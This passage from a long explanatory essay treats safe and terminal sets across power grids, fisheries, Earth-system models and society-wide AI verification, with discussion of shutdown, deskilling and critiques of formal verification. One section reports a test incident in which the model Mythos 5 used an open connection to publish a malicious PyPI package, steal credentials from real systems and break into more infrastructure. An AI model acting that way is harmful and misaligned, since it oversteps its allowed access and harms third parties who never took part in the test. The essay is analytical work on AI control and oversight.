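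In the example, losing the first line moves the grid from normal to alert. Getting back to normal resembles recursive feasibility, because operators look for a new state from which the grid could survive another failure. Grid rules commonly set a time limit for this, although the article that defines the states doesn't give one. If a listed failure happens once a week on average and operators need 30 minutes to restore the margin, a second failure will happen before they finish about once every six and a half years. If they need two hours, this will happen about every 19 months. Both figures assume that failures are independent, which they aren't in a storm.

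The resemblance is incomplete, because the normal state requires only that the grid stay within its limits after a failure, even if operators can't then make it normal again. Suppose the city has only 300 MW of spare local generation. The grid still passes the N-1 test with imports of 900 MW. But after the first failure, operators can only reduce imports to 600 MW, so they can't restore the margin without disconnecting customers. To be sure of restoring it, they would have had to keep imports at or below 800 MW from the start. The N-1 test corresponds to a single round of the deletion algorithm, with the listed failures as the disturbances.

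Even the 800 MW rule covers only two failures. If lines kept failing and nobody repaired them, no level of imports would be safe, so operators could keep the grid within a safe set forever only if there were also limits on how often components fail and how long repairs take. Nobody has proved that such a set exists for a national grid. Operators rely on simulations, experience and reserves, with automatic disconnection of customers as a fallback.

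### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that about 31,500 MW of load was lost and that restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years, and the first of its kind.

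The new element was excessive voltage. Voltage in a grid depends partly on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Coils called *shunt reactors* and many generators absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

Before the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, operators damped some oscillations in the grid. Their measures also raised the voltage, which was still within the operational range. This timeline comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the findings.

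| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32 | Operators have about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity connected |
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberia loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

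Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and protection systems disconnected more generators. Renewable generators with a *fixed power factor* made this worse, because they absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional generators did not meet the requirements for voltage support. Many protection settings also differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid.

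ENTSO-E found no single cause. Applying the N-1 rule relied on generators staying connected and absorbing reactive power as the voltage rose, and that assumption failed. A contingency study can capture a chain reaction only if its model includes what triggers each further failure. If the real settings differ from those in the model, an event entered as one failure on the contingency list may cause dozens.

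Spain's upper voltage limit was 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. One of the causes ENTSO-E lists is the small margin between the Spanish limit and the voltage at which generators disconnect. A grid could therefore stay within the limit and still be very close to a cascade, much as the car 10 m from the wall still satisfied its distance constraint.

The fallbacks were also unsuitable. Operators had to connect shunt reactors by hand, but only 24 seconds passed between the first disconnection in the table and the loss of the lines to France and Morocco. Automatic defence plans did disconnect customers. This helps when there is too little generation, but it tends to raise the voltage because it leaves lines more lightly loaded. ENTSO-E now recommends updating the defence plans to deal with fast voltage changes, improving voltage control and changing protection settings. Operators thus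 add to the list of failures they prepare for after each new kind of accident.

### A viability kernel for anchovy and hake

Fisheries regulators usually set catches one species at a time. A common reference point is the *maximum sustainable yield*, the largest constant catch that a stock can support. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2009) instead computes a kernel for two Peruvian species together, the anchovy and the hake that eats it.

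The state consists of the anchovy stock *y* and the hake stock *z*, both measured here in millions of tonnes. The actions are the fishing efforts *v* and *w*, which give yearly catches of *vy* and *wz*. With the parameters that the researchers fitted to data from 1971 to 1981, the model is

new *y* = *y*(2.25 − 0.0335*y* − 1.22*z* − *v*)  and  new *z* = *z*(0.945 + 0.0485*y* − *w*).

Anchovies multiply more slowly when they are crowded or when there are many hake, and hake multiply faster when there are many anchovies. The ecological constraints are stocks of at least 7 million tonnes of anchovy and 200,000 tonnes of hake. The economic constraints are yearly catches of at least 2 million tonnes of anchovy and 5,000 tonnes of hake.

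For this model, the deletion algorithm stops after one round. A state is in the kernel exactly when both stocks are above their minimums and would still be above them a year later if the fleets took only the minimum catches. This condition is enough because the fleets could then fish both stocks down to exactly their minimums. From there, an unfished anchovy stock would grow to about 12.4 million tonnes in a year and an unfished hake stock to about 257,000 tonnes. This growth is more than the required catch, so the fleets can catch all of it every year and leave the stocks at their minimums, which have the same role here as the parked car.

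The researchers set no upper limit on hake, but the kernel has one because too many hake would eat enough anchovy to reduce the stock below its minimum. Their formula gives the following limits.

| Anchovy stock | Largest hake stock in the kernel |
|---|---|
| 7 million t | 598,000 t |
| 10 million t | 832,000 t |
| 16 million t | 944,000 t |
| 30 million t | 774,000 t |
| 50 million t | 323,000 t |

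The limit falls again for very large anchovy stocks because crowding slows their growth. A sea with 7 million tonnes of anchovy and 700,000 tonnes of hake meets all four minimums, but no fishing policy could keep it within the constraints.

De Lara, Ocaña and colleagues (2011), in *Ecosystem Viable Yields*, use the model to calculate how much fleets could be sure of catching every year. Starting from the 1971 stocks, they find yearly catches of 5.4 million tonnes of anchovy and 56,800 tonnes of hake. They call these figures "crisis limits" rather than targets, because a fishery that needs such large catches starts close to the edge of its kernel. Raising the minimum catch for one species can also reduce the safe catch for the other. The formula requires separate control over each species. If the same nets catch both, the kernel is smaller, because the fishing effort that suits one stock may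 be wrong for the other.

### How uncertainty shrinks the kernel

The original study assumes that the model is exact. *Robust Viable Analysis of an Ecosystem Model* (Regnier and De Lara, 2014) adds disturbances to the growth of both species, with bounds taken from the model's ten yearly errors. In the worst years, the anchovy's growth factor was 0.25 lower than predicted and the hake's was 0.38 lower.

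The robust kernel is noticeably smaller. One reason is that when stocks are at their minimums, the worst year would push hake below its minimum even if nobody caught any. The model predicts that the hake stock will grow to 1.28 times its size in a year without fishing, but in the worst year it shrinks to 0.90 times its size. The state the original proof relies on is therefore no longer safe, and managers have to keep a reserve of hake or of the anchovies that hake eat.

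Regnier and De Lara tested a grid of 900 disturbance combinations within the bounds and found that two of them determined the result. One was a bad year for both species, and the other was a bad year for anchovy with a good year for hake. When they enlarged the disturbances in both combinations by more than 20%, the kernel became empty, as the reactor's safe set did when the disturbance was too large for the controller.

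This leaves little room for error in the bounds. If years are independent and alike, there is a one in eleven chance that next year will be worse for a given species than all of the previous ten. The researchers also chose a period without a strong El Niño after 1972, although Peruvian anchovies are very sensitive to such changes in the ocean. Bounds taken from that period are therefore least reliable in strong El Niño years, when they are most needed.

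Of the eleven yearly observations, only the one for 1971 lies inside the kernel, and it also lies inside the robust kernel for the observed errors. According to the model, the fishery could therefore have met all its constraints. In reality, catches in 1971 were very high, and the stocks remained well below their minimums for fourteen years. This doesn't refute the kernel, because the fleets did not follow a policy that would have kept the stocks inside it. But the kernel is still unconfirmed, since the 5.4 million tonnes might have been too much in a sea with other predators the model leaves out, such as mackerel and seabirds. De Lara and colleagues say their figures are not proposals for current quotas.

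Regnier and De Lara do not recommend the robust kernel as a complete decision tool. Removing all risk requires sacrifices from society, and they consider those sacrifices unjustified when no catastrophic or irreversible event is likely.

### States of the Earth that need more or less management

A viability kernel shows whether people can keep a system within its constraints, but not how much work this will take. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, add this distinction. They compare humanity to people in a boat on a river that runs through sunny and dark regions. The sunny regions are the desirable states, the current is what happens without intervention, and rowing is management. The main regions are:

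- *Shelters*, where the boat stays in the sun forever without rowing.
- *Glades*, from which people can row to a shelter without leaving the sun.
- *Lakes*, where people can stay in the sun by rowing, but can reach a shelter only through the dark.
- *Backwaters*, where people can stay in the sun by rowing but can never reach a shelter.
- *Abysses*, from which the boat will end up in the dark forever whatever people do.

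The first four together make up the viability kernel. There are also intermediate regions, such as *eddies*, where people can return to the sun repeatedly but can't stay there.

An invented example with one variable shows how the regions arise. Suppose a pollution level must stay below 100, and managers can reduce it by up to 2 units a year compared with leaving it alone.

| Pollution level | Yearly change without management | Yearly change with full management | Region |
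|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | −1 | −3 | Shelter |
| 30 to 50 | +1 | −1 | Glade |
| 50 to 60 | +3 | +1 | Backwater |
| 60 to 80 | +1 | −1 | Backwater |
| 80 to 100 | +3 | +1 | Abyss |

At 40 and at 70, pollution rises equally fast without management and falls equally fast with it. From 40, people can bring it below 30 and then stop managing it, but from 70 they can only bring it down to about 60, where the natural rise becomes too strong to push it lower, so they have to keep managing it forever. A check that covers only a few years would not distinguish the two levels, so it could approve a policy that lets pollution drift from 40 to 70 and permanently removes the option of stopping.

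*Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019) applies the classification to a model with three variables: excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. A learning program chooses global policies, such as taxing fossil fuels or accepting lower growth. If renewable knowledge is large enough at a critical point, the system enters a shelter, where management can stop; otherwise it ends in a backwater. In the program's results, the timing of policy changes is crucial, and reaching the shelter requires both a period of lower growth and a shift away from fossil fuels.

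In this model's shelter, economic output grows without limit whatever policy people choose. This growth is safe only because the model contains nothing else that it could damage. Adding a fourth variable, such as land or fresh water, might turn the shelter into a glade or an abyss.

In a lake, a planner can either keep managing the system forever or pass through an undesirable state to reach lasting safety. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that climate policy might involve this choice, because a rapid move to a carbon-free economy could temporarily reduce welfare in poorer countries. A planner whose constraints must hold at every step would never accept that reduction. It would keep managing the system forever, even if one interruption could be disastrous. Whoever writes the safety specification for an AI system meant to stabilise the climate would therefore have to make a political decision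 about who may bear temporary losses.

*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) gives formal definitions that let a computer find the regions in small models. Heitzig and colleagues leave realistic models of the Earth to future work, because they have many more variables and would need better numerical methods. The definitions also account only for extremely small perturbations, so a large volcanic eruption or a war could push the real system out of a shelter.

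### Planetary boundaries

The planetary boundaries framework is a better-known way to define safe conditions for the Earth. It sets limits for nine global processes, including climate change and changes to the biosphere. According to *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024), the limits jointly define a "safe operating space" that resembles the Holocene, the period of fairly stable climate in which human societies developed. Switzerland has used the framework in its sustainable development strategy and regularly compares its environmental footprint with the boundaries.

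The boundaries are constraints, like the car's minimum distance from the wall. Staying within all nine today does not show that anyone can stay within them tomorrow. Suppose the concentration of a greenhouse gas is 10 units below its limit and rising by 2.5 units a year, and society can lower that rate by at most 0.25 each year. Stopping the rise takes ten years and adds 12.5 units, so the concentration will exceed the limit. The 12.5 comes from the car's stopping-distance formula, *v*²/(2*b*), where *v* is now the yearly rise and *b* is the most that society can lower it each year.

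The framework's supporters intend the boundaries to be more than a list of limits. *Conceptualizing World-Earth System resilience* (2022) describes them as defining a *basin of attraction* for Holocene-like conditions, a set of states from which the Earth would return to those conditions by itself. If that were established, the safe operating space would contain a shelter. But setting nine limits does not establish it, because the processes affect one another, and values that are acceptable separately may be unstable in combination. The paper also adds minimum levels of resource use for a decent life, which shrink the permitted region and could leave some of it without any safe policy.

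Heitzig and colleagues propose several levels of boundary, based on what people can still achieve from each side. Their "no-regrets" boundary surrounds all the states from which management can still reach a shelter, including some that are undesirable today. Crossing it would permanently rule out reaching a shelter, even if every current indicator remained acceptable. A government that monitored only the nine original limits could miss the crossing.

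### What real events have tested

The safe sets for grids, fisheries and the Earth differ most in how much contact they have had with reality.

| | Power grid | Anchovy and hake | World-Earth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Many thousands | 2 | 3 |
| Who acts | Operators, generator owners and automatic devices | One manager who controls both catches | One program that sets world policy |
| What is assumed bounded | Failures, which come from a list and one at a time | Errors in growth, within the range of ten years | Perturbations, which must be extremely small |
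| Tested outside the model | Yes, by real failures | No, because the fleets fished differently | No |

The grid has the weakest mathematical guarantee but the best evidence. Its components fail often enough for operators to learn whether the N-1 rule works, and before the Iberian blackout, Europe had gone more than 20 years without one as severe. That record is much weaker evidence about new kinds of failure than about familiar ones.

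Operators could also learn from the failure, because power was back within a day and grids elsewhere in Europe were barely affected. A fishery that leaves its kernel may need more than a decade to recover, so its managers get few chances to correct a wrong model. A mistake about the Earth's shelters could be permanent, and they cannot be tested on a separate system first.

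## Candidates for a terminal set for a whole society

A society depends on its power grid, food supply and climate all at once, and increasingly on AI systems. If an AI system may act only during verified periods, each period has to end in a state that people can maintain with or without the system. Nobody has proved that such a state exists for a whole society, but several proposals describe conditions that might be enough.

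### Five tests

The tests below adapt the requirements for a planner's terminal set and a monitor's safe mode to a society. They do not come from a published standard.

1. Somebody can measure whether society is in the set.
2. From every state in the set, some available action keeps society there, whatever disturbance occurs within the stated bounds.
3. Some person or body has the authority and the capacity to take that action in time.
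4. The AI system under verification cannot weaken that capacity.
5. Society can reach the set before the verified period ends.

The car in front of the wall passes all five tests. Its sensors give distance and speed, braking keeps it in the braking set, the controller operates the brakes, driving doesn't disconnect the brakes, and every plan ends in the set. Authority and capacity have separate tests because a real model of a society is likely to leave them out. In a complete model they would be part of the state, so the invariance condition would already cover them.

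No source applies these tests to the five candidates, so the verdicts in the table are judgements.

| Candidate | Measurable | Can be held | Someone can act | Safe from the AI | Reachable in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI switched off | For known copies | If nothing it started is still running | On the operator's own machines | Not if people depend on it | For the model itself |
| Essential services run without AI | Yes, through drills | With enough staff and supplies | Yes, one service at a time | No, skills fade with disuse | Only if the skills are still there |
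| Preserved boundaries | Partly | Unknown | No | Unknown | Not for violations by other people |
| No worse than without the AI | Only in some domains | Not in general | No | No | Only at the start |
| Existential security | No | By definition | No | Unknown | No |

### The AI switched off

An operator can see whether a model is running on its own machines, stop it within seconds and leave it off. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware to make this easier, such as chips that provably stop after a set time or obey a remote kill switch. With time-limited chips, the model stops unless somebody renews the time limit, so inaction leads to the safe state.

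But "off" describes only the model, and a terminal set also has to cover the continuing effects of the model's actions. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which the AI developer Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, describes an example from a test in which its model Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The model found instructions for the company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

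The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, including a malware scanner at a security company. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up, and the model used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure.

Anthropic doesn't discuss what switching off the model would have undone, but the sequence of events allows a fairly clear answer.

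| When the model is switched off | What this prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before it publishes the package | The whole attack | Nothing outside the test |
| Just after it publishes the package | Its use of the stolen credentials | A live package that other systems go on installing |
| After the scanner runs the package | Its use of the stolen credentials | The package, and credentials at the collection point |
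| After it uses the credentials | Further break-ins by the model | All of that, and whatever it changed or copied |

Once the package was public, stopping the model would not have dealt with most of the consequences, so other people had to. PyPI could withdraw the package, the owners of the 15 systems could check them, and the security company could replace its credentials.

A better version of this candidate requires that the model is off and that everything it started elsewhere has either ended or is controlled by somebody who can end it. A monitor could enforce the second condition by letting an agent publish only to registries from which the agent's operator can withdraw a package. Baheri and Wei's certificate for tool-using agents assumes that halting is always safe, and this rule would help make that assumption true.

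Even the better version would have failed the measurement test in this case. Anthropic believed the test machines had no internet access, so its list of outside processes would have been empty. It discovered the incident in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. The model's own judgement could not make up for the missing measurement, because the model considered whether it was on the real internet and recognised that publishing the package would then be a real attack, but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models, which it had left out of these tests, would have blocked the behaviour.

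Even with a complete list of outside processes, switching off the model would be unsafe if a hospital or power grid could no longer work without it.

### Essential services run by people

A second candidate is the set of states in which people could keep hospitals, water, electricity, food supplies and payments running if every AI system stopped. Operators can measure this by switching off the AI for a shift and recording what the staff can still do. They also have the authority to go back to manual work, at least within their own service. How long they could keep working manually depends on staff, spare parts and supplies, which they can count.

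The weak point is that using the AI reduces the skills the fallback needs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall, and it covers one skill over a short time.

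A service can lose its fallback while still passing every drill. Suppose a grid control room needs 40 qualified people to run without AI and starts with 60. Once an AI system takes over the routine work, a tenth of them lose their qualification each year. Training a replacement takes two years, and nobody is in training.

| Year | Qualified staff | Could work without AI today | Could still be ready every year from now on |
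|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 54 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 49 | Yes | Yes, if training starts now |
| 3 | 44 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 39 | No | No |

In year 3 the control room passes its drill, but it will be short of staff in year 4 whatever the managers do, because new trainees won't finish until year 5. With nobody in training, the safe set starts at 45 people rather than 40. Managers who rely on the drill make the same mistake as the planner that checked only the distance to the wall.

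*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a broader loss of capacity. It argues that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI systems replace people in one role after another, that reason to serve them weakens, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Ammann, a co-author, lists the same concern among the ARIA programme's open questions, asking whether institutions can absorb the new technology without losing the means by which people now hold them accountable.

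This matters for authority as well as skill. A government might keep the legal power to return services to manual operation long after voters and workers had lost the means to make it do so. This argument about mechanisms is plausible, but it doesn't measure how fast the loss would happen.

An AI system could contribute to such a loss while doing exactly what people ask. In the control room, for example, every request to the AI could be reasonable and every answer correct. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that matching human intentions is not enough for safety, and that preserving people's long-term agency may be a more robust standard.

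Skills that take two years to rebuild can't be restored within a one-month certificate, so people have to maintain them throughout. Operators could run some shifts without AI, and restrict the AI's role when too few people remain qualified. Maintaining the skills costs money every year and helps only in an emergency, so managers will be tempted to cut it. With such limits in force, this candidate comes closest to passing all five tests, though only for one service at a time.

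### Preserved boundaries

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, has proposed a more ambitious condition. His plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), which he has since marked as largely outdated, rests partly on a "deontic sufficiency hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, there is a set of features of the world's future over a finite period that people can understand, each with a best possible score of zero. Humanity would very probably survive if every feature stayed close to zero, and technology within reach of present science could keep them there.

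He hoped to find such features in the boundaries around people. One way to define a boundary is as a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings. If *B* is the blanket, *I* the inside and *O* the outside, then

P(*I*, *O* | *B*) = P(*I* | *B*) × P(*O* | *B*).

Once somebody knows the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives no further information about the inside. For a person, the blanket is roughly the skin and the sense organs.

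*Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, a post that Dalrymple endorsed, collects his remarks on how an AI system might use this idea. He imagined a "night watchman", an AI system whose only purpose is to guarantee everyone's basic security and which has enough power to do so. Its score would be the score of the worst-off citizen, based on violations of that person's boundary and any shortfall in their basic access to natural resources. Great benefits to a million people therefore could not make up for an attack on one.

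In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple agrees that the boundaries are mainly those of people and, to some degree, of animals, nations and institutions. He also agrees that protecting them would not be enough for safety, and that a specification would also need to include things such as clean air and water. The scheme covers violence and pandemics, which cross a boundary, but not cancer, which develops inside one. A commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubted that any finite set of rules would be enough.

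Instruments can detect a knife or a virus crossing a boundary. Manipulation is harder to detect, because a misleading sentence enters through the eyes and ears just as useful information does. Dalrymple wants the formalism to protect autonomy as well as bodies, so it would have to distinguish misleading information from useful information. Consent causes a similar problem, because a system that strictly protected boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour even if the patient wanted the operation. Dalrymple hoped that "boundary protocols" could deal with this, but he did not see how to work out the mathematics.

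Institutions are harder still. A commenter on the dialogue points out that law and custom determine the boundaries of property and towns, so there may be no single natural boundary. The commenter also questions where the boundary lies even for bodies, asking how much alcohol one person can serve another before it counts as a violation.

The candidate also covers two quite different sets. In one, nobody may violate a boundary. The world is outside that set today, since people commit violent crimes every day. Moving into the set and staying there would take a protector with power over everyone, and Dalrymple thought it would have to make credible threats of force. No existing body has that authority. He also accepted that a single failure of the protector could be final, which means there would be no independent fallback.

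If the rule covers only the AI system's own violations, the AI can keep to it by holding back. Dalrymple planned something like this for an initial period, in which only the effects of the AI's own actions would count. Such a rule is much easier to satisfy, but other people and other AI systems can still do harm.

Neither version deals with the end of the period. Dalrymple suggested limiting the top-level policy to some number of decades, so that the AI system would have no reason to lock in its influence after that. But such a system would also have no reason to leave people in a good position when the period ends. It might use up a town's food reserves in the last month without crossing anyone's boundary. The features in his hypothesis describe finite periods, so a verifier would have to add a terminal condition, such as enough food and working farms.

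### A world no worse than without the AI

Comparing outcomes with those in a world without the AI seems to avoid the need for a complete definition of safety. Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual". Before the AI system has acted, doing nothing is always available and meets this limit exactly.

After the AI has acted, doing nothing no longer brings back the world as it would have been without it. The comparison can also become easier to pass as people come to rely on the system. Suppose doctors at a hospital make 20 serious errors per 10,000 patients, and an AI system would make 25, so it fails the test. The hospital uses it anyway, and after five years the doctors are so out of practice that they would make 30 errors without it. The system now passes, even though it still makes 25 errors.

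Small permitted increases can accumulate in the same way. If each monthly certificate allows the AI to add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, compared with doing nothing that month, ten years of certificates can allow an extra 12 percentage points.

A fixed baseline, the world in which nobody had ever used the AI, would avoid both problems, but nobody can observe it. A hospital can approximate it by keeping some wards free of AI, which also keeps their doctors in practice. A whole society has no such comparison group, so its baseline would have to be estimated entirely from a model, and the estimate would get worse every year.

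The baseline may also be unsafe. If a war or a pandemic would happen without the AI, a world with the AI and the same disaster still meets the specification. The comparison limits the danger an AI system adds but doesn't keep society within any particular bounds.

### Existential security

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term *existential security* in *The Precipice* (2020) for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example by killing everyone.

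This state is defined as one where risk stays low, so it automatically passes the test of being holdable. The viability kernel also passes by definition, but in both cases we can't learn from the name alone which states belong to the set or what to do in them. Nobody can count existential catastrophes to estimate their frequency, no single body controls all the main risks, and no one expects to reach such a state within a verified period of a month. Such a state might require the annual risk to keep falling, as some of the survival calculations for random systems do.

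A verifier might still use existential security as a distant target. A certificate could require that society can still reach it when a period ends, rather than that society has reached it by then. The "no-regrets" boundary that Heitzig and colleagues define for models of the Earth works this way. But a proof would need a model of every route to existential security and everything that could block those routes, so it would be harder than a proof for any other candidate.

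### What critics say about open-world models

All five candidates need a model of the part of the world they cover. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that such models will not support strong guarantees for serious AI threats any time soon. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour "over short periods of time".

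One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that its onboard software would not fail because of certain internal faults. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Eliminating all the software risk would lower a 50% failure rate only to 40%.

His second example is a DNA synthesiser that provably makes nothing harmful. He argues that predicting a new virus's effect would require simulating a whole body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A reader objected in a comment on the article that Dalrymple and colleagues had asked only for a machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens.

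Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related criticism in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He says a world model moves the problem instead of solving it, because somebody must then show that the model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He adds that parts of reality are unknown, which is worse than being complicated. For example, biologists still can't say what much of the RNA in the human body does. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several safety methods, but he objects to excessive claims about it.

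Supporters answer that a guarantee needs only a sound overapproximation, which can be imprecise. A DNA checker, for example, could reject any virus with a protein that might let it enter a human cell. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't need to simulate a body.

This reply works for a DNA synthesiser because refusing an order is safe. A cautious model blocks some useful products but leaves everyone as safe as before. Someone who runs a power grid or a food supply can't refuse to act because the model is imprecise. For these systems, a cautious model can leave no safe set, as it did for the car surrounded by traffic on a motorway.

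Supporters largely accept this limit. They recommend guarantees for domains with solid science and without chaotic dynamics, and they do not expect to specify safety for a chatbot or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Critics complain that supporters point to these domains when they discuss feasibility and to powerful general AI when they argue for urgency. Supporters answer that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses. For a terminal set, that answer works only if the domains can be combined.

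### When safe domains share people, power or networks

Dalrymple and colleagues describe compositional verification, in which engineers split a safety proof into smaller proofs about components. Contracts at the interfaces specify the assumptions about other components that each proof can use. The components of a society share resources, so engineers can count the same resource twice in separate proofs.

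Suppose a storm leaves a hospital and a waterworks on a shared line that carries 5 MW. The hospital needs 3 MW, and the waterworks needs 4 MW. Each could run forever if it had the line to itself, so each has a valid safe set. Together they need 7 MW, so no division of the 5 MW keeps both running.

A short check can miss this problem when the services have reserves. If the hospital has a 6 MWh battery, and the waterworks has enough stored water to save 12 MWh of pumping, the two reserves can cover the 2 MW shortfall for nine hours. An eight-hour check of both services together would find a permitted plan. But no joint safe set exists, so one of the services has to fail if the storm damage lasts longer than nine hours.

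With a contract, the engineers would find the problem in advance. Each service would have to prove that it can stay safe with a fixed share of the power, and the shares could not add up to more than the line can carry. If the hospital gets 3 MW, the waterworks gets 2 MW and has no safe set. If the engineers strengthen the line to 7 MW, both services can prove that they stay safe, and the combined set is invariant.

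Services can also depend on each other. A power grid may need working telephones to coordinate its staff, and the telephones need power. The proof need not be circular. If both services start within their limits, and each stays within its limits for the next hour whenever the other did so in this hour, then both stay there forever. But this doesn't show how to recover if both fail at once, when engineers need telephones to restart the grid and power to run the telephones. Every state in the safe set must therefore include a way to restart one without the other, such as charged batteries or a separate radio network.

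Reserve staff are harder to divide among services than reserve power, because a hospital, an ambulance service and a care home may each list the same nurses. Those nurses may also have to stay at home if schools close. Shared equipment also undermines calculations that treat failures as independent. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each at most once in *n* uses, they fail together at most once in *n*² uses. With *n* = 100, that is once in 10,000. If both components depend on a network that is down once in 1,000 uses, they fail together at least ten times as often.

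Some connections between systems are not covered by any contract. Mythos 5 had no information that the security company existed, and the company was not involved in the test. They were connected through PyPI, where the model could publish packages and from which the company's scanner installed them. An engineer who verified the test environment and the scanner separately would have noticed the connection only if both verification models included the registry.

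Verified domains can therefore be combined if the contracts cover everything the domains share. Covering everything is realistic for a hospital and a waterworks on one line. For a society, somebody would have to keep a complete list of shared people, supplies and networks, and update it as AI systems created new connections.

### Four weaker substitutes

Each of the following substitutes gives up part of what a society-wide terminal set would provide. The claims in the table are invented examples.

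| Substitute | Example of a claim it could support |
|---|---|
| A set that depends on stated assumptions | The hospitals stay open as long as no more than one region loses power at a time |
| A set for one domain | The AI system that schedules this grid always leaves it in a state that the staff can manage |
| A finite guarantee that people renew | The system stays within its limits this month, and people can take over at the end |
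| A bound on total risk | The chance of a disaster within ten years is at most 1%, including the chance that the model is wrong |

As with the self-driving car, a conditional set is most useful when its assumptions fail slowly. The number of qualified staff falls slowly enough for managers to react, but an assumption about how an enemy or an AI system will behave may fail without warning.

A terminal set for one domain supports the most detailed claim, because engineers can measure its variables and test its fallback. Even if every domain has such a set, the sets don't support the claim that society is safe until somebody has checked what the domains share.

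Renewable guarantees support a lasting claim only if each one includes a safe handover, as in the runtime architectures with a fallback controller. For the grid scheduler, a monthly certificate could require three conditions to hold at the end of the month. First, the staff have passed a drill without the AI, and there are enough of them to keep passing. Second, every outside process that the AI started has a person who can stop it. Third, the grid has enough reserves for the staff to take over that day. No source proposes this exact combination, but an operator can record the quantities used in each condition.

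Such a guarantee also needs somebody willing to refuse to renew it. If a month without the AI would cost a country billions of pounds, its government may extend an expired certificate and hope that nothing goes wrong. The deadline is more credible when the fallback costs less to use, which is another reason to hold regular drills.

A bound on total risk can be divided among certificates as a risk budget. If 120 monthly certificates share a budget of 1% equally, each month's risk can be at most about 1 in 12,000. The total risk is no more than the sum of the monthly bounds, even if failures in different months have related causes. But the certificates probably share a world model. If there is a 0.5% chance that the model is wrong in a way that leads to disaster, that chance takes up half the budget before the first month, and stricter proofs can't reduce it.

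A budget can also cover an unlimited future, but only if the yearly allowance keeps shrinking. An operator could use half of the 1% in the first year, half of what remains in the second, and so on. By the twentieth year, the allowance would be about one in a hundred million. A verifier could support a figure that low only if the world had become much safer, or if the AI system had much less power to do harm.
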